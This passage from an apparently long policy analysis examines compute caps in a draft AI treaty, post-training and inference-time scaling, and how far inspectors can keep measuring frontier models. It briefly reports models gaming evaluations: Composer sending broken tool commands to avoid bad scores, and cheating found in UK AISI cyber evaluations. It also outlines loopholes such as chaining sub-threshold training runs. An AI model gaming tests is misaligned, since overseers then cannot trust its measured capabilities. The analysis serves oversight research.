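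Developers had typically spent about 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. New techniques then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and tripling post-training costs far less because its budget is smaller. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, it could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. The true budgets are private, and the tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate that varies by benchmark.

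OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same treatment and got an even better model. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the training tasks and the computing power for experiments, since each reinforcement learning attempt takes more computing with a larger model. OpenAI was also under pressure from competition to release something soon. The final training run shrank, but OpenAI's total spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

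SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* makes the stronger claim that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o's base model. That would mean OpenAI got 18 months of progress from post-training alone. Epoch AI thinks o3 may have come from a different base, GPT-4.1. If SemiAnalysis is right, a ban on new pretraining from the day GPT-4o's base was finished would not have prevented o1, o3 or the GPT-5 series.

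The clearest cases from 2026 come from Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents. In February it released a coding model called Composer 1.5. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes scaling up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model as the previous version, until post-training had used more compute than pretraining. Cursor built its next two models, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The *Composer 2 technical report* describes continued pretraining focused on code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning in realistic sessions with Cursor's own tools. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* attributes that model's improvement to more training and harder tasks on the same Kimi checkpoint. Composer 2.5 ranked third on one index of coding agents and first on a hard coding benchmark, according to *Cursor Fits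 Its Model to Its Agent*.

Cursor says 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training, which leaves 15% for the base model. A regulator that counted only pretraining would have missed nearly six times as much compute as it recorded. This would hardly have mattered when developers used 100 times more compute on pretraining than on everything else. Scher and Thiergart used pretraining compute as their measure in 2024 but warned that agreements might later have to cover post-training or inference. A regulator would also have to add up work by different companies, which for Composer 2.5 were one in China and one in the United States.

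### MIRI's ceiling and real budgets

MIRI's draft treaty caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP. It counts any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, so a company couldn't use the higher pretraining limit by calling its work continued pretraining. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates several reinforcement-learning budgets that can be compared with this cap. The o3 figure below is a guess. It assumes that o1 used as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, a model with similar scores, and that o3 used ten times as much as o1, as OpenAI has indicated.

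| Model | Reinforcement-learning compute | Compared with 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | About 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 2,500 times below |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 1 to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP | At the ceiling or just above |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 times above |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Perhaps 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 60 times above |

The ceiling would have stopped DeepSeek-R1 and almost certainly o3. Nvidia might have had to trim its run slightly. Microsoft wouldn't have had to report its reinforcement learning, since the draft requires reports only above 10^22 FLOP. The ceiling would also have stopped Composer 2.5, unless Kimi K2.5 took less than about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP to train. That is hardly plausible for a model this strong, since it would be less than a hundredth of the figure for DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1. Reinforcement learning budgets have probably grown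 a lot since. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that companies were rushing to raise this spending from about $1 million to hundreds of millions of dollars. By Epoch AI's conversion, hundreds of millions of dollars would buy more than 10^26 FLOP, over a thousand times the ceiling.

The ceiling is strict, but the two models in the table that used the least compute suggest a way around it. Before the reinforcement learning, Nvidia fine-tuned its model on data that included reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used data from OpenAI's o3-mini. Nvidia's model reached scores comparable to those of R1 and o1. Under a treaty, the models that took the most compute would already exist, and developers could train other models on their output. The ceiling would prevent a developer from repeating o3's training at full scale, but a developer might still pass on much of what a strong reasoning model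 can do to dozens of older models. Those models would move towards the level of the best existing one without exceeding it.

Many of the 2023 methods would also remain legal. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Fine-tuning a model of that size with 0.1% of its original compute would take 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which the draft would allow with approval. Using 0.04% would take 8 × 10^21 FLOP, which would not have to be reported. These runs would also be inexpensive. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, so a run at the legal maximum would cost roughly $170,000.

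### Adding up small runs

The draft's ceiling applies to each run separately. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, each starting from the previous run's weights, would total 9 × 10^23, more than DeepSeek used for R1. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each run and would presumably notice the series. But sixty runs of just under 10^22 FLOP would match the compute used for R1, and none would have to be reported.

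This loophole is of little use to a small secret group but very useful to a large company in a data centre that inspectors already monitor. The largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored would need 14 months for sixty such runs, even at full speed. Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently, and at the 30% utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's run, the sixty runs would take about four years. A company with 100,000 H100s could finish them in under six hours.

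A regulator could close this loophole by counting all the FLOP anyone has used to train a model's weights since the agreement began. The draft's wording might already allow this, because it defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, and a chain of runs could count as one process. Inspectors would need to know which weights each run started from. They could find this out in monitored data centres, but hardly at all for open-weight models trained on small clusters.

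It is also unclear how to count reinforcement learning, because much of the computation is ordinary inference, in which the model makes attempts at tasks. The draft lists reinforcement learning among training runs but doesn't specify whether the attempts count towards the limit. If they don't, a company could generate them on chips that are supposed to serve customers and use its allowance only to update the weights. This would resemble the data buy-backs that the AI Futures Project wants companies to agree not to do.

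### Do the gains run out on an old base?

A cap that ignored post-training would do less harm if post-training could add little more. Toby Ord examines one form of it in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* He finds from OpenAI's published results that developers have to use 10,000 times as much computing for reinforcement learning to get the same improvement as using 100 times as much to run the model. Companies could make such increases while they were starting from very little, but he expects them to become impractical soon.

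*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that reinforcement learning yields something like a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining, and that this gets worse as tasks get longer. In pretraining, a model gets something to learn from at every word. In reinforcement learning on a long task, it may generate more than a million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) and then learn only whether it passed or failed, which is at most one bit of information.

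Cursor's experience also suggests that the base model matters, since it found that better pretraining reliably led to better agents after reinforcement learning. After upgrading Kimi K2.5 twice, Cursor began training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times more total compute. Cursor may have expected less from a third upgrade, though it may also have wanted its own base model.

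The 18 months of progress that SemiAnalysis describes and Cursor's repeated improvements on unchanged base models are evidence on the other side. Counting bits also leaves out how useful each bit is. A pass or fail on a hard engineering task may teach a model more of what its developer wants than a thousand words of web text. Reasoning models also improved quickly despite the poor ratio. The published curves for o1 and DeepSeek-R1 show accuracy rising roughly linearly with the logarithm of reinforcement-learning compute, with no plateau at the sizes tested.

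These findings conflict less than they seem to. If performance rises with the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same improvement but takes ten times as much compute as the last. Progress can then look steady while companies keep multiplying their compute budgets, and slow sharply when they stop. Epoch AI expected this slowdown once reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining, with growth in reinforcement learning compute falling from tenfold every few months to about fourfold a year. By February 2026, Composer 1.5 had used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

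A logarithmic curve also means that a model's potential gain under MIRI's ceiling depends on how much reinforcement learning it has already had. An extra 10^23 FLOP would add about 17% to DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement-learning budget and less than 2% to the figure guessed for o3, but it would multiply the budget of a model that had received only 10^21 FLOP about a hundredfold. The strongest reasoning models would therefore hardly improve from more reinforcement learning under the ceiling, while older or neglected ones could improve a lot.

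The same may be true of individual skills. Companies have concentrated on maths and coding, so a model may have had a great deal of reinforcement learning but very little in planning laboratory work, for example. If each skill has its own curve, a legal training run on a neglected skill would start near the bottom, where improvement takes the least compute. Reasoning training does carry over to many other tasks, so some of those easy gains would already have been made. Nobody outside the companies can say how many are left for a particular dangerous skill, and an inspector would have to train the model on that skill to find out.

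### Test results that expire

A test result describes one set of weights, which may no longer be in use once the owner trains the model further. daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* summarises an extreme case, in which Cursor turned user feedback into training signals and shipped a new version of Composer every five hours. At that rate, 34 to 67 new versions would come out during a full METR evaluation, which takes one to two weeks.

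Each new version differs only slightly from the last. In the trial daily.dev describes, the share of the model's edits that users kept rose by 2.28%. But small changes accumulate, and they affect behaviour as well as skill. Composer learned to avoid bad scores by deliberately sending broken commands to its tools. An inspector who tested for such behaviour a month earlier might have found nothing.

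Larger upgrades can make a test result badly out of date. On Ho and colleagues' 2025 capability scale, a tenfold compute-equivalent gain equals about eight months of frontier progress at the recent pace. If training accounts for half of the gain from reasoning, as Epoch AI estimates, an inspector who tested a model just before its reasoning training would have underestimated its capability by about four months of progress, counting only the gain from training. The conversion to months is rough because the scale is uncertain and the gain differs by task.

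Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures starting below the dangerous level of capability to allow for later improvements. Regulators would still have to decide how large to make it. A buffer large enough for the biggest gains in the 2023 survey would restrict many harmless models, but one based on the typical gain would be too small for the skills that fine-tuning improves most.

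Inspectors could instead measure the room for improvement by training each model on a dangerous skill up to the legal limit and then testing it. This is an aggressive form of elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance during a test. The result would remain valid while the owner made smaller changes, and for an open-weight model it would cover modifications that nobody reports. At $170,000 a run, doing this once for 100 models would cost $17 million, more than the $10 million mentioned earlier for CAISI. The true cost would be higher, because Epoch AI suspects that the experiments needed to make reinforcement learning work may cost far more than the final run. Inspectors would also have to build the training tasks, and they might do it less well than a determined attacker. Even a good result would hold only until someone found a better training method, and inspectors would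 then have to repeat the work on models that nobody had changed.

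## How much capability can be bought at run time?

A model's owner can get better results from it without further training by using more computing each time it runs, which is called inference-time scaling. Inspectors would therefore have to retest even a model that is never trained again. The proposed caps and pauses leave inference-time scaling open to paying customers, so an inspectorate that relied on a cap or pause to stop frontier capabilities from advancing would need to know how much this scaling can improve them.

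### Four ways to spend more

The simplest way to increase a model's capability at run time is to let it reason for longer before it answers. Hsu, who worked on OpenAI's entry for the International Mathematical Olympiad, told Scientific American that letting the model think for hours "gave surprising gains".

A user can also make many attempts and keep the best one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and a reliable check shows which attempts worked, then N independent attempts succeed with probability

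1 − (1 − p)^N.

Repeated attempts can make an unreliable skill reliable, but they do little for a skill the model almost entirely lacks. A model that solves a task 2% of the time has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. If it solves the task only 0.01% of the time, 100 attempts raise the chance to just 1%.

A user can also split a job among several copies of a model, with some working on parts of it and others checking the results. Or an engineer can write a better harness, which takes engineering time but may make the model cheaper to run.

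The weights stay the same in every case, but the gains can be large. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had a rating of 3,055 when it played without looking ahead, which is about professional level. When it searched through possible moves, its rating was 5,185, far above any human's.

### Swapping training for run-time computing

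Researchers knew about the trade-off between training and run-time computing before reasoning models existed. In 2021 Andy Jones trained programs to play the board game Hex and found that ten times more computing in training could replace about 15 times more computing during play. Citing a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson for Epoch AI, Ord writes that ten times more run-time computing can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining, and that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

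Ord concludes that this weakens any rule based on training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* first made his argument in February 2025. In his later example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's ceiling, uses 10,000 times more run-time computing and performs like one trained with 10^27, roughly the size of today's largest runs. Ten thousand is four tenfold steps, so the rule of thumb gives a gain equal to between 81 and 10,000 times more pretraining, a range that includes Ord's factor of 1,000. However, the model's gains may level off before the fourth step. The larger model's owner can also use more run-time computing, and Ord expects the most capable models to remain those that had a lot of training.

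Run-time spending can also be selective. A user can spend 1,000 times more on one hard problem and nothing extra on the rest, whereas extra pretraining makes every use of a model more expensive. Ord suggests that someone who needs only a few results might spend 100,000 times more on each. A company that used even 100 times the usual computing for all its customers could handle only 1% as many tasks on the same chips. Heavy run-time spending therefore matters more to inspectors worried about one dangerous result than to those worried about mass use.

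Two replies to Ord dispute how much of recent progress depends on costly inference. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* notes that models now take on bigger jobs, which also cost more when people do them. It counts extra spending as inference scaling only if the cost rises relative to what a person would charge. It suggests that each model has a range in which doubling the spending lets it do tasks twice as long, with diminishing returns beyond that. Better models extend the range. The charts illustrate this idea with made-up data and don't test it. If the idea is right, a cap that stopped new models would also keep the range from growing, and extra spending would soon bring poor returns.

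Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that more run-time computing is often a cheaper way to improve results than more reinforcement learning. In the OpenAI chart that Ord relies on, 100 times more run-time computing raised a model's score on a maths contest from about 20% to about 80%. Epoch AI adds that the returns may be better than Ord estimates, because his figures mostly cover longer reasoning and leave out repeated attempts. It disagrees with Ord mainly about how long the expense lasts, since the price of any given capability falls quickly.

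### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player has to work out without instructions. It scores how efficiently the player solves them compared with people. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, both on the same day and on the same private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the cost of each run:

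| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarise long histories. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% with no reasoning effort, 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort. On games that Astra solved in both setups, the adapter runs were 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens.

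OpenAI had found the same effect five weeks earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and summarise its history. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long.

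OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize ran the Astra tests itself. The standard harness arguably handicaps the model, but ARC Prize has good reason to keep it, because it gives every company the same conditions. This is a problem for inspectors, because customers get the version without the handicap. An inspector may also need the developer's help to test that version, since even ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

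Outsiders can build strong harnesses too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands open-source harness, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. Strands is describing its own product, so this is weaker evidence than the Astra result.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a clearer case of outside work. ARC-AGI-2 is an earlier set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Johan Land, an independent researcher, had existing models propose answers separately in text, images and code. A judge model then read the reasoning behind all the candidates in one long prompt and picked a winner. In February 2026 the system led the verified leaderboard with 72.9%, at $38.99 a puzzle. The best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%.

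Land's judge could pick a correct answer that only a minority of attempts had reached, which majority voting can't do. He also found that detailed prompt templates and repeated refinement made results worse, because the candidates became too similar. He trained no new model, so a compute cap would not have stopped him or anyone who copied his published code.

### What $220,000 bought in mathematics

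Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, left hundreds of open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 of them, all conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose the ones he thought most difficult and interesting. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. It got one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

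Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two Claude models solved none. The run cost about $20,000 per model. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and varied setups, and it solved 5 in total. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
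| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Spending eleven times as much produced two and a half times as many solutions, and the average cost of a solution rose from about $10,000 to $44,000. Most of the money went on failed attempts. Astra never solved 63 of the problems, and it made between two and five full attempts on 56 of those, for a total of 172. Either the chance of success on these problems was very low or the budgets were too small.

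The comparison is rough. Epoch AI didn't know Astra's prices in advance and calculated its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's lower rates, so attempts in the main run could use $545 or more. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the score by excluding a $405 solution to problem 1, but Astra had already planned its work around the wrong budget. The extra attempts also differed in budget and setup, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) leaves a systematic study of spending to future work. Requiring a Lean proof also makes the task harder, since a model can find a correct argument but run out of budget before finishing the Lean proof.

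Company announcements can make such results look much cheaper. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the token cost of finding ten new results with an internal version of Astra at roughly $2,000, or $200 each. That price appears to cover only the problems it solved. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. A $300 test in August was therefore a poor guide to what was possible by the autumn, though the count doesn't show how much of the difference came from better models and how much from bigger budgets.

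### Where the returns flatten

The examples all come from tasks with checkable answers. A proof checker or a game can tell good attempts from bad ones at almost no cost. Suppose instead that a checker accepts every right answer but also lets through a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

If 2% of attempts are correct (p) and the checker accepts all of those plus 5% of the wrong ones (f), only 29% of accepted answers are correct. More attempts produce more accepted answers, but 71% of them are still wrong and the user can't tell which, so a better checker would help more than a larger budget.

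Ord expects the largest gains on tasks with objectively verifiable answers, such as some maths and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. Hacking fits this description well because its successes and failures are clear. Planning work with a pathogen fits less well because a model can generate a hundred protocols, but someone has to test them in a laboratory. Longer reasoning might still improve each protocol.

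Extra thinking time has limits even on checkable tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as thinking time increases. In the standard harness, Astra gained 21 points between low and medium effort and only 3 between extra high and maximum. Ord writes that no amount of extra computing gets past such a plateau until engineers find a better technique. Engineers have found some, and OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more computing than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

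### A jump in level or steady growth?

A single increase in run-time spending gives a frozen model a one-time gain in capability. On Ho and colleagues' 2025 capability scale, ten times more run-time computing would match about four to eight months of frontier progress at the recent pace, if it has the same effect as 3 to 10 times more pretraining. On the same assumption, a hundredfold increase would match 8 to 17 months. Redwood Research guesses that on easily checked tasks, eight times more computing might double the length of task a model can do. By that rule, a hundredfold increase would let a model do tasks 4.6 times as long, which is about nine months of progress if time horizons double every four months. The two estimates roughly agree, but both rest on guesses.

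As with reinforcement learning, each further gain of the same size takes another tenfold increase in run-time spending. Someone who has gone from $10 to $1,000 a task must pay $10,000 for the next gain, and few answers are worth that much.

Steady growth needs run-time computing to keep getting cheaper. The computing a dollar buys has risen about 1.3-fold a year, according to Barnett's study of past discoveries. On its own, that would add only half a month to a month of progress each year. Better software for running models would add more, and so would the inference-only chips of the hardwired pause.

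Prices for a fixed level of capability have fallen much faster. Epoch AI estimates that they fall very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, and eight months later GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold. At 10 times a year, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds that prices have fallen remarkably fast, but adds that much recent progress on hard benchmarks has depended on more expensive models.

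If run-time computing itself became 5 to 10 times cheaper every year, a frozen model would gain about three to eight months of progress a year. But much of the fall in price comes from new, smaller models that match older, larger ones. The earlier dates for legal runs catching up already include that progress, and a strict cap could slow it. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks overstate what these small models can do and that very small ones may never become strong agents.

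Prices can also rise. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts a computing shortage that would raise the price of the best models, while ordinary users would move to cheaper ones that would soon catch up. Under a cap, this could limit the most expensive capabilities to rich users for a while.

Developers could also turn a run-time gain into a lasting one. They can let a model think for a long time, train it to give the same answers quickly, and then repeat the process with the improved model. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero this way, and it improved for 40 days before reaching a plateau. Ord points out that nobody has yet shown this working for language models, and warns that progress could be very fast if it worked. The training step would count towards a post-training ceiling such as MIRI's, so inspectors would at least have a rule to enforce.

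Gains from better harnesses are harder to forecast, because the jump from 62.7% to 99.9% came with a lower bill. They are more like algorithmic progress than the result of extra spending. Companies that couldn't train larger models would probably move engineers to harness work, so a cap might speed up these gains.

### What a test certifies

A model can therefore become more capable after its last test, even if its weights stay the same. An inspector who tested Astra only in the standard harness would have put it at 62.7%, while a customer using OpenAI's own tools could have reached 99.9% the same day. A model may also have abilities that nobody has asked it to use. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the commentator Ryan Fedasiuk, who says that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable have since proved one of Astra's ten results through their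 ordinary chat interfaces. By then people knew that a proof existed, which makes it easier to find one.

A sound certificate would have to state the weights, the harness, the budget per task and the date. Comparisons have to match on these too. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the press, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses.

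Testing at higher budgets gets expensive quickly. Suppose an inspectorate has 200 tasks, makes six attempts at each, as METR does, and assumes that an ordinary user spends $10 per task. The last column uses the $10 million mentioned earlier for CAISI.

| Budget per attempt | Cost of one model's test | Tests that $10 million would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $10 (1 times the user's) | $12,000 | 833 |
| $100 (10 times) | $120,000 | 83 |
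| $1,000 (100 times) | $1.2 million | 8 |

A second harness doubles every cost. Testing 100 existing models at the highest budget would cost $120 million. If users spent $300 a task, as in the Erdős tests, each cost would be 30 times as high, and testing one model at 100 times the user's budget would cost $36 million. An attacker would spend far less, because he needs only one result from one model and can easily spend $1,000 on it.

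Inspectors could save money by raising the budget only on some of the tasks a model fails. Testing all 200 tasks at $10, 50 of the failures at $100 and 10 at $1,000 would cost $102,000, about a thirteenth of the cost of testing all 200 at all three budgets. But inspectors would miss some tasks that can be solved with more money. Bigger budgets and repeated attempts solved 3 of the 66 Erdős problems that Astra had failed within $300. An inspector who retested a random 10 of the 66 would have had a 61% chance of leaving out all three.

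High-budget tests also give early warning. If prices keep falling 5 to 10 times a year, a test at 100 times a user's budget shows roughly what that user will be able to afford in two to three years, and a test at 10 times shows about a year ahead. The tests give this warning only for known harnesses, and a rich attacker can already afford the higher budget.

### Limits on inference

The simplest way for governments to limit run-time computing would be to cap how much a provider may use on one request. But a user can spread a hundred attempts over a hundred accounts or several companies, so providers would have to identify their customers and compare records with competitors. Even then, someone running an open-weight model on private chips would escape the rule.

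A ceiling on the total number of chips would be easier to check, but it would do little to stop a determined user. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. At a hundred agents per job, that would be enough for 330,000 to 1.7 million simultaneous jobs. Governments would have to cut the chip supply enormously to hinder an attacker with one target.

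Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to monitor all inference, because inspectors would first have to find every copy of a model. They see promise in using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and watching that data centre closely. This could work for a company's newest model, but not for weights that people have already downloaded.

Much of the technology for enforcing a training cap would not help limit capability gained at run time, because its designers want to leave inference alone. Scher and Thiergart favour limits on the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links inside the group and a slow link to the outside. The slow link would carry a chatbot's text but not the data that large training runs exchange. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips to distinguish training from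 inference, so that people can keep using existing AI with fewer inspections.

Limits on inference would intrude on far more people than limits on training. Inspectors of large training runs deal with a few companies and perhaps dozens of models. Inspectors of inference would have to look at what people ask for, including their medical questions, legal problems and unpublished code, to judge whether a job was dangerous. Even a limit on quantity alone would need records of who used how much. Ord adds that inference doesn't need one huge data centre, so data-centre monitoring, customer checks and export controls would all work less well.

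Ord suggests that regulators could set thresholds by capability instead, and assume a large run-time budget when they test for it. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to take run-time computing into account. Regulators could also keep a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models with the post-training needed to use a lot of run-time computing. He concedes that this would blur the clear line that makes FLOP thresholds useful, and inspectors would have to decide which models had crossed it.

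## Would inspectors catch up while the limit held?

Run-time computing, further training and better algorithms all raise F, the level of the frontier. Whether inspectors catch up depends equally on M, the highest level they can measure reliably. The assumption in the illustrations so far has been that M rises at half the frontier's old speed. A cap or a pause would also change how fast M rises. Inspectors would have time for slow work, but their own AI tools would stop improving, and they would have to spend much of the first year counting chips.

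### What a steadier target allows

Tests built on long tasks would benefit most from a limit, because a bigger budget doesn't shorten each attempt. A task that takes a skilled person 160 hours occupies that person for a month. Three attempts at each of 50 such tasks come to 24,000 hours, about twelve and a half working years, so 25 people would need six months. The tasks also have to be written. If time horizons double every four months, models go from 16-hour tasks to 160-hour ones in a little over 13 months. A team that took a year to write and time the tasks would get about a month's use out of them. If progress were half as fast, the team would get more than fourteen months.

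Slower frontier development would also give inspectors more time to write new tests. Suppose one team needs two weeks to evaluate each model. It would have 12 weeks a year left for writing tests if companies released 20 models, and 42 weeks if they released five.

Inspectors would spend some of the spare time repeating tests. METR runs each task six times, which leaves a standard error of about 20 percentage points on a task the model completes half the time. Halving that error takes 24 runs. The runs are quick, but people have to read the suspicious ones, and in July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. UK AISI has also released software that continues a test where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate has settled, which should make repetition more efficient.

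Elicitation would improve too. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that when a system completes a task, testers know for certain that it can do at least that much. Testers raise this lower bound by trying other harnesses, bigger budgets and fine-tuning, but at present they start again with each new model. With a fixed set of models, they could continue until new attempts stopped producing gains, which is about as close as anyone could come to knowing they had caught up.

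Test scores would keep rising while the limit held, even for models that hadn't changed, and inspectors might mistake improvements in their own testing for a breach of the limit. UK AISI has found that letting agents use more computing during tests changes even how fast frontier models appear to improve.

It is also easier to write questions a model hasn't seen once it has stopped training. When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks, OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. It built a replacement from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, that had become public more recently. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. During a pause, new flaws would become public every month, and testers could use them to build exams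 that no existing model could have seen in training.

A pause could also keep the results of studies with volunteers from going out of date before publication. In mid-2025 researchers ran a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology, and the results came out in February 2026. If time horizons doubled every four months, they grew three- to fourfold in between, so the results described models that companies had already surpassed. Under a pause the results would have stayed current, provided that companies had not improved those models much, and researchers could have run a second trial on the same models to check the first.

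### When the testers' tools stop improving

An inspectorate that does most of its testing with AI agents would find those agents frozen along with everything else. Evaluators already get some help from AI. UK AISI has used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) expects models to do most security work soon. If better agents are part of the reason that M rises, a limit that slows the frontier slows the inspectors as well. Their speed can be written as

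m = h + a × f

where f is the frontier's speed, h is the progress inspectors make through their own staff, money and access, and a is the fraction of the frontier's progress that reaches them as better agents. The gap then changes each month by (1 − a) × f − h.

If a is below 1, slowing the frontier always helps inspectors, though by less than it seems. If a were above 1, inspectors would gain more from each better model than they lost by having to test it, and a limit would set them back. Nobody has measured a. METR's researchers found that none of the evaluations models wrote for them were useful, which suggests that a is small for designing tests. It is probably larger for running tests and reading logs.

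If h = 0.25 and a = 0.25, with f = 1 as the frontier's old speed, inspectors move at half that speed while the frontier advances freely, as in the earlier illustration. If the frontier stops, they slow to a quarter of its old speed, and closing a 12-month gap takes 48 months instead of the 24 it would take at half speed.

Inspectors could partly catch up while the limit held. Like any user, they could use more computing power for each agent and write better harnesses. They might also get stronger agents. Evaluators often have to test an unreleased model with tools built on public ones, but the strongest existing models could become available to them during a long pause. If inspectors used a copy of the model being tested, though, it might not judge that model's cheating reliably.

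Regulators could also exempt safety testers from the limit. Article IV, paragraph 4 of MIRI's draft treaty lets the coalition's technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. An exception could permit a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP, or give smaller monitored runs a presumption of approval. The United States and China could each veto any exception.

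In principle, an inspectorate could train a better testing agent than anyone else is allowed to have. But an agent able to test whether other models can break into a hardened network would itself be one of the best hackers in existence, so the inspectorate would have advanced the frontier in order to measure it. Narrower exceptions look safer. For example, the draft counts fine-tuning as training, so inspectors would need an exception to give a model more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training and see what it could then do.

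The AI Futures Project has a similar difficulty with its rule that AI research may use only models at least nine months old. It would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. Without the exemptions, a company might have to test its newest model with agents at least nine months old.

### Chips, budgets and fading urgency

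The body that tests models would also have to enforce the limit. Under MIRI's draft, governments would have 120 days to locate every cluster above 16 H100s, move it to a declared site and register it, and they would update the register at least every 90 days. The body would have to approve each transfer of chips, with 14 days' notice, and check the code and data of every monitored training run. Countries could also demand inspections of suspicious sites, up to 20 a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues plan seven divisions for the body, and only one, Technical Reviews, seems meant for testing models.

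Someone who can spot a forbidden technique in a training script can probably also design a hard evaluation, so many of the same people would be needed for both jobs at once. The first months of a low cap are the best time to catch up, because better algorithms have not yet had time to weaken it, but that is also when registering chips would take the most staff.

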